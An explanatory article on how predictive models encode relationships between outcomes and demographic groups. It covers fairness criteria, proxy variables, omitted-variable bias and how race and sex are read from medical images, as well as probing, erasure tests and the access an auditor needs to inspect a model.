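# How models encode relationships between outcomes and demographic groups, and how audits inspect them

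## What does it mean for a model to encode a relationship between an outcome and a group?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use predictive models to estimate facts they do not yet know about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether an X-ray shows a disease, or whether a candidate would do a job well. These facts are called outcomes. A group is a set of people who share a demographic attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, or a combination of them. Many outcomes are more common in some groups than in others (glaucoma, for instance, is far more common in older people), and a model fitted to data about people will usually learn some of these differences. It can also exaggerate them, or introduce differences that do not exist in the outcome. All of these are group-conditional relationships, meaning that an outcome, a score or a decision is distributed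 differently in one group than in another. A claim that a model "encodes" such a relationship may refer to its decisions, its internal workings, or its response to a name on a form, and the relationship can be present in one of these and absent from the others.

### From past examples to a decision

A developer starts with past cases whose outcome is known. For a lender, these are old loans, each with the borrower's details (income, debts, payment history) and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions for these cases are close to the known outcomes. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that the lender reads as a probability of repayment. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score as a lookup table that gives, for every combination of details, the share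 of people with those details who have the outcome. Real models only approximate this table, because most combinations appear rarely or never in the data.

The lender decides whether to approve the loan by comparing the score with a threshold that people choose. The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set it high. Some differences between groups arise only when the threshold is applied.

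### Four quantities and three criteria

Write Y = 1 when a person has the outcome (here, repays), A for the person's group, R for the score, and D = 1 when the decision is yes. The expression P(Y = 1 | A = a) stands for the probability that Y = 1 among people in group a. Four quantities then describe a group:

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group that has the outcome. It describes the people, whatever model the lender uses.
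- The selection rate, P(D = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision.
- The error rates compare decisions with outcomes. The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of would-be repayers who get a yes. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of would-be defaulters who get one.
- The probability of the outcome given the score and the group, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a), is how often people in group a with score r do in fact repay.

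Nobody can require a model to equalise base rates, but each of the other quantities has a criterion that requires it to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups, which requires a score to be correct as a probability in every group. For example, 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 should have the outcome.

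### A lending example

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 2 would repay. The model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3. Both are accurate, since 80% of the people with the high score would repay and 30% of those with the low score would. The lender sets its threshold between them, so it approves everyone with the high score, which is 600 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and refuses everyone else.

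| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 600 | 200 |
| – would repay | 480 | 160 |
| – would default | 120 | 40 |
| Low score, refused | 400 | 800 |
| – would repay | 120 | 240 |
| – would default | 280 | 560 |

The lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group 1 (a selection rate of 60%) and 200 of 1,000 in group 2 (20%), so demographic parity fails. Among those who would repay, it approves 480 of 600 in group 1 (a true positive rate of 80%) and 160 of 400 in group 2 (40%). Among those who would default, it approves 120 of 400 in group 1 (a false positive rate of 30%) and 40 of 600 in group 2 (6.7%). Equalized odds also fails, because both rates differ between the groups. Calibration holds exactly, because applicants with a high score have an 80% chance of repaying in either group, and those with a low score have a 30% chance.

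So a creditworthy applicant from group 2 is half as likely to get the loan as one from group 1, even though the score is equally accurate as a probability for both groups. Most of group 2's creditworthy applicants (240 of 400) have files that look to the lender like those of people who mostly default. A real lender would not learn this, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

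Researchers disagree about which criterion should matter. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, because if the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The lender could also reach parity by approving 400 of group 2's low scorers at random, most of whom would default. Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for every group, but *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that this misdescribes what calibration guarantees. If group 2's 200 high scorers were 100 women, of whom 90 repay, and 100 men, of whom 70 repay, the score would still be calibrated for group 2 as a whole, but it would understate the women's chances of repaying and overstate the men's. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and balanced errors are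 compatible only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, so a lender generally cannot satisfy both criteria.

A reader can learn very little from a reported false positive rate without knowing what a positive decision means for the person. In the example it is a loan, which is a benefit. In fraud detection it is an investigation, and in criminal justice it may be a refusal of parole. Credit modellers often treat default as the positive outcome, and *Classification* warns that this inverts the meaning of false positives and false negatives. With default as the positive outcome and refusal as the positive decision, the false positive rate in the lending example becomes the share of good payers whom the lender refuses: 120 of 600 in group 1 (20%) and 240 of 400 in group 2 (60%). The same decisions therefore give group 1 the higher false positive rate under the original coding and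 group 2 the higher rate under this one.

### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers also measure how well a score separates people before anyone picks a threshold, usually with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the lending example, a random repayer in group 1 outscores a random defaulter with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and ties with probability 0.38, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. For group 2 it is 0.67. The score ranks group 2's applicants less accurately, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

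Real disparities can also arise when a model's scores are shifted for one group. Adding 0.1 to every score in a group leaves the order within the group, and so its AUROC, unchanged, but more of its members then clear a shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals that record patients' race. No model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital. At the shared threshold, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups for 107 of the models in one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 in the other, by a median of 6. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed these gaps, and one that retrained its model to remove them might have been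 changing the wrong part of the system.

### Three senses of "encode"

Everything so far concerns disparity, meaning that decisions or errors differ between groups. A model can also encode a group in the sense of readability, where someone who inspects the model's internals can tell which group a person belongs to. Researchers usually do this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the group from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Finally, a model can encode a group in the sense of use, where its decision changes when only the group signal changes, such as when the name on a résumé is replaced with one that suggests a different group and the qualifications stay the same.

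Disparity can exist without either of the others. For example, a lender's model could take one input, years at the current address, that has the same distribution in both groups, so that 500 applicants in each clear the threshold. If 450 of those 500 repay in group 1 but only 250 do in group 2, and 150 of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the true positive rates are 450/600 = 75% and 250/400 = 62.5%. Yet nobody could infer an applicant's group from anything inside the model, and there is no group signal to change. (A gap in selection rates, by contrast, always makes the group partly predictable from the score. In the earlier lending example, guessing "group 1" for every high score and "group 2" for every low one would be right for 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants.) More commonly, the inputs include a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the group, and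 disparity and readability then occur together whether or not the application form records race or sex.

In medical imaging, a model can encode patients' sex even when the fairness gap between the sexes is near zero. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes an experiment on RAD-DINO, a network that turns chest X-rays into lists of numbers for other models to use. The researchers first removed much of the information about sex that a linear probe could find, which left the probe with an AUROC of 0.683. A small neural network still recovered sex from the same numbers with an AUROC of 0.994. The fairness gap was near zero both before and after the removal.

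It is also well documented, at least for language models, that a model can contain readable information it barely uses. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how the open model Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats. The distances between groups inside the model partly match the distances between their real opinions, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of the model's prediction error. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already reported that probes found a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring what the model loses, a method now known as erasure. A loss after erasure is still open to interpretation.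 Ageing and glaucoma both alter the optic disc, so removing age from an eye model may also remove signs of disease, as *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) points out.

A model can use sex without producing a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally qualified, and half of each group applies for engineering jobs and half for nursing jobs. A model invites only the men who applied for engineering and the women who applied for nursing to interview. Both sexes have a selection rate of 50%, and if qualified people are equally common in all four combinations of sex and job, the error rates match as well. Yet swapping a man's name for a woman's on an engineering application changes the decision from an invitation to a rejection. Readability can also fail if the last number the model computes records only whether sex and job "match". Half the people with a match are men and half are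 women, so no one can infer a person's sex from that number alone. Effects in opposite directions can cancel, so the near-zero gap in the X-ray study does not prove that the disease predictions ignore sex.

Outside constructed cases, a test that detects a model using group information also tends to show a disparity between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed only the race or gender signals in job applications and found that language models' interview rates differed by up to 12%.

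### What an audit can examine

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific, named system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. The auditor may work for the company, but not on the team that built the system. The paper calls auditors "internal" if they have a contract with the organisation under audit and "external" if they don't. External auditors choose their own targets but struggle to get information, and what they can find out depends heavily on which of three kinds of access they have.

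Decision records show what the system did to real people, so they are the natural evidence for disparity, and they need not be detailed. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection model for childcare benefits in 2021 using only counts of right and wrong decisions by gender. Those counts then served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. However, small samples can mislead. In a simulated audit of a model that predicts reoffending, the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one.

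Records cannot show whether a model uses a person's group to make its predictions. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only outcomes, groups and predictions, and proved that no such test can distinguish between certain situations with quite different underlying causes. The table in the lending example would look the same whether the model scored people on income alone or took their group directly into account.

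Test queries show more directly whether a model uses group information, because the auditor can submit two inputs that differ only in the group signal. Being able to query a model and see its outputs is called black-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also have the model's internals ("white-box" access), training data and documentation. Only access to the internals lets an auditor test whether group membership can be read from the activations, or erase that information and see whether the decisions change.

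Whether access to a model's internals is worth fighting a reluctant company for depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. When the auditor's own model was reasonably large, allowing more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and an auditor can see those outputs by querying the classifier.

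In Goyal and colleagues' simulation, the result flipped when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts it as a strength of black-box audits that their results must match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the answers come from the system, for the input the auditor sent. When the simulation's auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, it detected the substitution no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved only with access to raw scores and hidden layers. These were toy classifiers with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank's credit model, but the weakness probably will, because an auditor who sees only decisions has to trust the company that they came from the model.

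## How does a model learn a group difference when it is never told anyone's group?

A lender that wants its model to ignore race usually starts by deleting race from the data. The model can still learn a difference between racial groups, because income, address and credit history differ between those groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, concludes that deletion is generally insufficient for this reason. In a linear regression, one of the simplest predictive models, one can calculate exactly how much of the group difference remains.

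### When the group is an input

A regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let y be the amount a borrower repays, in thousands of dollars, and x the borrower's income on a standardised scale. Let a be 1 for people in group 2 and 0 for people in group 1. Suppose the true relationship, leaving out a constant, is

y = βx + γa + noise

β is how much more people repay for each extra unit of income, and γ is the difference in repayment between members of the two groups with the same income. A model that receives both inputs learns both numbers, and its predictions for the two groups form parallel lines. The developer can add a term δ·x·a, which gives group 2 its own slope, β + δ. Separate slopes help when an input predicts repayment better in one group than in the other. For example, the length of a credit history might predict repayment well among people born in a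 country but poorly among recent immigrants, who have had little time to build one.

Developers of US criminal justice tools avoid using race as an input. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reviewed eight common tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and none used race. Any racial difference in their scores has to come through the other inputs.

### What happens when the group is dropped

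Suppose the lender deletes a and fits the regression on income alone. Least squares, the standard fitting method, sets the weight on x to Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of income and repayment divided by the variance of income. Substituting the true relationship for y, and assuming that the noise is unrelated to income, gives

Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = [β·Var(x) + γ·Cov(x, a)]/Var(x) = β + γ·Cov(x, a)/Var(x)

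The ratio Cov(x, a)/Var(x) is the slope of a regression that predicts group membership from income. If β = 1, γ = −2 and the ratio is −0.3, then people in group 2 repay $2,000 less than people in group 1 with the same income, and higher earners are less likely to be in group 2. The weight on income is 1 + (−2)(−0.3) = 1.6. Within either group, an extra unit of income goes with $1,000 more repaid, but the model adds $1,600. The other $600 is in effect a guess about the person's group, and it also lowers the predictions for low earners in group 1.

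If the groups are equally large and income has a variance of 1, these numbers imply that average income is 1.2 units lower in group 2. Its members therefore repay $3,200 less on average, $1,200 because of income and $2,000 because of γ. The income-only model predicts a gap of $1,600 × 1.2, or $1,920. That is $720 more than the $1,200 due to income, so the model recovers 36% of the $2,000 due to γ. In a linear regression, this share always equals R², the fraction of the variation in group membership that the remaining inputs account for. The model recovers nothing if γ is zero or if the inputs are unrelated to the group, but collecting more data does not prevent the recovery.

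Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives a made-up example in which salaries equal 1,000 plus 100 per year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A regression on education alone, fitted to ten people, predicts 602 plus 128 per year of education. The steeper slope puts immigrants at a disadvantage because they have less education on average in the data. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the original salaries, 333 in the model's predictions and 260 if education counts at its true rate. Leaving out immigrant status therefore removes most of the 500 penalty, but 73 of it remains. Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the group is likely to amplify discrimination, which is true here compared with the 260 gap but not with the original 760.

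The same thing happens in more flexible models, including neural networks. The best possible prediction from x without a is βx + γ·P(a = 1 | x), so the model adds the group difference γ multiplied by the probability, given x, that the person belongs to the group.

Calling an input a proxy can mean different things. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes an input's capacity to reveal the group from the model's use of that input. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) requires both, so a proxy must correlate closely with the group and influence the output. Some legal scholars also require that the input be useful because it reveals the group. In the lending example, the ratio of −0.3 reflects income's capacity to reveal the group, the weight of 1.6 reflects the model's use of income, and the extra 0.6 reflects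 the part of that use that comes from the group.

An auditor can look for that extra part by fitting the regression with and without the group and comparing the weights on income. Tschantz warns that this test can mislead. If two inputs are identical, ridge regression (a method that favours small weights) gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included and 1 when only one is. Each then looks like a proxy for the other, and the auditor needs knowledge of the subject to tell which one is the proxy.

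### Many weak proxies

A model can learn a group difference from many inputs that are each only weakly related to the group. Suppose each of many traits, such as a taste in music or a favourite shop, occurs in 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, independently of the others within each group. Guessing someone's group from one trait is right 60% of the time. Going with the majority of the traits is right 85% of the time with 25 traits and 98% with 101. A linear regression that includes these traits but not the group recovers 4% of γ with one trait, 51% with 25 and 81% with 101. Real traits are correlated within groups, so the share would rise more slowly, but lenders and advertisers may hold thousands of them.

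*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding. Its example is a Facebook profile with the fields for sex and "interested in men/women" deleted. An earlier study found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends could still predict whether he was interested in men. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

Redundant encoding can also keep a model's accuracy almost unchanged when its developers leave out the group, which makes a common reassurance easy to misread. Yang and Dobbie describe two tools, the Classification of Violence Risk for psychiatric patients and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for reports of child abuse, whose developers left out race and reported that this made little difference to accuracy. In the regression above, deleting the group adds γ²·Var(a)·(1 − R²) to the average squared error. This is close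 to zero when γ is small, but also when the other inputs predict the group almost perfectly, so that R² is close to 1. The change in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these is true.

### A target that measures the wrong thing

Models often predict a substitute that is easier to measure instead of the real outcome. If the substitute relates to the real outcome differently in each group, even a perfect prediction of the substitute will carry that difference.

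The best-known case is a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the model's inputs, its scores and the target it was built to predict, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

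At the 97th percentile of the model's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because the model predicted how much patients' care would cost the following year, although the programme was meant for people with complex health needs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as transport and work, worse treatment by the health system, and less trust in it. The score was close to calibrated for cost within each group, so an auditor who checked it only against cost would have found little wrong. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

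To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced this rise, but the simulation only swapped patients and did not retrain a model. When the researchers did train new models, all without race as an input, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1% when the model predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

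The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Adding race to the inputs would probably have reduced the excess much less, because the original score already predicted cost about equally well for both groups and race could add little to that prediction.

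### Learning from past decisions

Training examples can also create a group difference that does not exist among the people the model will score. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are identical, and 700 in each would repay. A loan officer knows group 1 well and picks 500 of its members carefully, of whom 450 repay. The officer picks 500 members of group 2 at random, and 350 repay. The records show repayment rates of 90% and 70%, and a model trained on them will learn that gap if its inputs include group membership or a good proxy for it. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

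The lender cannot see this error, because it has no outcomes for the people it refused. Courts have the same problem with bail, since only released defendants have a chance to miss a hearing or be rearrested. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull addressed this problem in New York City, where courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random. They extrapolated from each judge's released defendants to estimate risk among all defendants, including those the judges detained. Most lenders and employers have no such natural experiment.

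Skewed decisions do even more damage when a model is trained to predict them, as when a hiring vendor builds a model to recognise people who resemble a client's current employees. Massachusetts alleged something similar about the student lender Earnest and announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

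Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for each college's average rate of loan defaults. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The document does not give the size of the difference. The model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen, so no algorithm had discovered this relationship. The rate also doesn't distinguish between graduates of the same college, so a reliable borrower from a college with many defaults loses points because other students defaulted.

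The office alleges that Earnest later designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the decisions made on refinancing applications. Until 2018, underwriters could override the first model with no written policy on when to do so, and the office called the resulting decisions arbitrary. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the default rate or a school's rank in any current or future model, and requires fair-lending tests every year. The tests may matter more than the ban, because a retrained model can shift weight onto any correlated inputs that remain. Earnest's models had also used the type of degree, which the settlement does not ban.

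### Remove the proxies, or let the model see the group?

Many legal scholars and policymakers want developers to delete both race and its proxies. The US Parole Commission, for example, dropped education and employment from its risk score because they were heavily correlated with race. But Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used inputs correlated with race in New York City's pretrial data. A developer who deleted every proxy would therefore have almost nothing left to predict with. Yang and Dobbie call developers' choice of which proxies to exclude "haphazard". The tools they reviewed all kept the current charge and criminal history, even though both correlated with race in the New York City data.

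Proxies can also carry information that a decision-maker has good reason to use. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that one could argue this about zip codes. In the lending example, 1.0 of the 1.6 weight on income reflects a real link between income and repayment within each group, so deleting income removes that 1.0 along with the other 0.6. Yeom and colleagues let an auditor exempt an input as a "business necessity", but someone still has to decide which inputs deserve it.

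The alternative is to include the group as an input, at least in training. Žliobaitė proposes fitting the regression with the group included and then replacing γa with the same constant for everyone. The weight on income returns to 1, and the finished model does not need anyone's group as an input. Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already argued in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* that eliminating proxy effects can reduce accuracy less than banning contentious inputs would. Yang and Dobbie tested two methods that use race only while estimating the model, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

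Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) go further in *Algorithmic Fairness* and would keep race in the finished predictor. They would pursue equity through how people use the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In their college admissions example, including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

We can test all of these proposals on the lending example. The table gives the predicted average repayment of group 2 relative to group 1, first with γ = −2 as before and then with γ = +2. With γ = +2, group 2 repays $2,000 more than group 1 at the same income. That could happen if employers underpay group 2, so that its members have steadier work records than others on the same pay.

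| Model | γ = −2 | γ = +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees income and group | $3,200 lower | $800 higher |
| Sees income only | $1,920 lower | $480 lower |
| Trained with group, then same constant for everyone | $1,200 lower | $1,200 lower |
| Sees neither | no gap | no gap |

A model that uses the group is the most accurate in both cases, but whether it is fairer depends on the sign of γ. When γ is negative, this model gives group 2 the lowest scores of any model in the table, and with a single threshold it would approve the fewest of that group's members. When γ is positive, removing the group variable harms group 2, because the income-only model ranks group 2 below group 1 even though group 2's members repay more. This is one way that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

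Žliobaitė's method removes the proxy effect in both cases, since the weight on income is 1 either way, but it helps group 2 in the first case and hurts it in the second. Its accuracy relative to the other models also varies. With γ = −2, it adds 1.0 to the average squared error, compared with 0.64 for the income-only model and 3.2 for a model with no inputs, which supports Pope and Sydnor. With γ = +2, the model with no inputs adds only 0.8, so it is more accurate than Žliobaitė's method. A developer therefore has to estimate γ before choosing a remedy, which requires data on people's groups.

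These calculations cannot determine whether the remaining $1,200 gap is acceptable. If group 2 earns less because employers discriminate, a model that gives income a weight of exactly 1 still carries that discrimination into its output. Arrest records that partly reflect where police patrol create the same problem. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that deciding what counts as a proxy is a political question that statistics cannot settle. It also objects to methods meant to remove race from other inputs, because courts and officials have historically used features such as ancestry and birthplace to decide a person's race.

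In the United States, the group-aware methods also face a legal obstacle. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, so the classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods meet the aims of equal protection because the methods use race only to stop it from affecting the predictions, but in 2020 they knew of no precedent that applied these principles to predictive algorithms. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law review article, describes the worry that courts will treat such corrections as intentional discrimination, and points out that a developer who discards demographic data to avoid this risk makes any bias harder to detect.

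## Do diagnostic models use the race, sex and age they can read from an image?

A hospital cannot delete race from a chest X-ray the way a lender can delete the race column from its records. Radiologists long saw no need to, because they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They kept working on images from hospitals outside the training data.

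The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. Networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and in most cases a ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. The results may differ for other kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race less well, apparently by relying on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

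The result was worrying because Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had recently found that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups. In MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, their models wrongly labelled sick patients "no finding" more often if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The models also raised fewer false alarms about these groups, so they were more likely to label these patients healthy, not simply less accurate for them. A natural suspicion was that the models recognised a patient's race and adjusted the diagnosis accordingly.

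### What a probe shows

A diagnostic network turns an image into a list of activations, often about a thousand numbers. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a disease score. To build a linear probe for race, a researcher freezes the network, records the activations for many patients, and fits a new last layer that predicts race instead of disease. The probe's AUROC on other patients measures how well it can read race from the activations.

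However, the probe has its own weights, so it may rely entirely on information that the disease layer ignores. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that sorts coloured shapes by colour. Shape plays no part in the model's answers, but a probe that weights the same activations differently may still identify the shapes perfectly. If a probe fails, the model probably isn't using the information, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses it.

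Their full study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), shows that a successful probe can be weak evidence that a model uses race to diagnose. On CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, a probe on a disease model's activations identified each racial group with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. A probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and one on a network with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of those two networks had been trained on X-rays, so neither could have learned to diagnose patients by race.

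### How erasure works

The simplest way to erase a group from a network's activations starts from the average activations in each group, μ₁ and μ₀. Their difference, d = μ₁ − μ₀, is the group direction. Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, written u, and the researcher then replaces each patient's activations x with

x′ = x − (u·x)u

This subtracts the part of x that lies along the group direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a network had only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) in one group and (1, −1) in the other, then d = (3, 4) and u = (0.6, 0.8). A patient with activations (2, 1) has u·x = 2 and moves to (0.8, −0.6). Both group averages move to (1.12, −0.84). Once the averages are equal, no linear probe fitted to these data can do better than a constant guess.

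The researcher then retrains the disease classifier on the new activations and measures the fall in its AUROC, which is the erasure cost. A more flexible probe may still detect the group, because groups with equal averages can differ in other ways. Sharma erased age and sex from the activations of RETFound, a network trained on 1.6 million retinal images. A small neural network could still tell patients over 60 from younger ones almost as well as before (its AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.715).

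### Shortcut or shared biology?

If the classifier becomes less accurate when age is erased, it may have been using age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as more likely to have glaucoma because older people more often do. That shortcut puts healthy older patients at risk of a false alarm. The drop in accuracy may instead reflect what Sharma calls overlap, meaning that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways. Overlap is a reason not to erase age at all.

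Matching patients on age can separate the two. Suppose 60 of 100 people aged 70 have glaucoma, and 20 of 100 people aged 50. A classifier that used only how old each eye looked would have an AUROC of 0.71. Pairing people who have glaucoma with healthy people of the same age gives 40 pairs of 70-year-olds and 20 pairs of 50-year-olds. Age is now equally distributed among the sick and the healthy, so the same classifier has an AUROC of 0.50, and a classifier retrained on the pairs would gain nothing from using age. Erasing age should not reduce its performance. But if glaucoma makes an eye look five years older, the sick member of each pair still looks older than the healthy one. Apparent age then has an AUROC of 0.78 among the pairs, and erasing it should still reduce performance.

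Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years, then retrained the classifier and erased age and sex again. Erasing any two directions can lower accuracy, so Sharma also shuffled ages and sexes among the patients, erased the resulting directions, and subtracted the average loss in accuracy from the loss for the real directions. In an early layer of one chest X-ray network, erasing the real directions after matching lowered accuracy by 0.023, and erasing the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.024. Without the control, the result would have looked like a strong overlap. Sharma repeated the whole procedure for 20 random pairings.

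The test covered three networks on two collections of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and three networks on chest X-rays. The table shows the largest AUROC loss among the three networks in each case, with the shuffled loss subtracted in the last two columns.

| Disease | All patients | Matched on age | Matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (PAPILA) | 0.090 | none | not tested |
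| Glaucoma (ODIR-5K) | 0.022 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.026 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The two losses of 0.008 disappeared once the pairs matched on sex as well as age, which suggests that the classifiers were using sex as a shortcut. An auditor who matched only on age would have attributed the losses to biology.

Sharma also checked the test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients for comparison, which strengthens the link between age and glaucoma, nearly doubled RETFound's loss from erasure among all patients, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the loss among age-matched patients barely changed (0.006 and 0.005). Sharma then planted an overlap by shifting the activations of diseased patients half a standard deviation along the age direction. The test detected it in both retinal and chest images,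 but the age-matched loss for the retinal images was only 0.007, compared with 0.125 among all patients, because the classifier rebuilt most of the erased signal from other, correlated activations. In one network, the test also wrongly identified a planted shortcut as an overlap in three of six trials, with false losses of up to 0.005, and Sharma treats anything smaller as undetectable. The test can therefore miss a moderate overlap.

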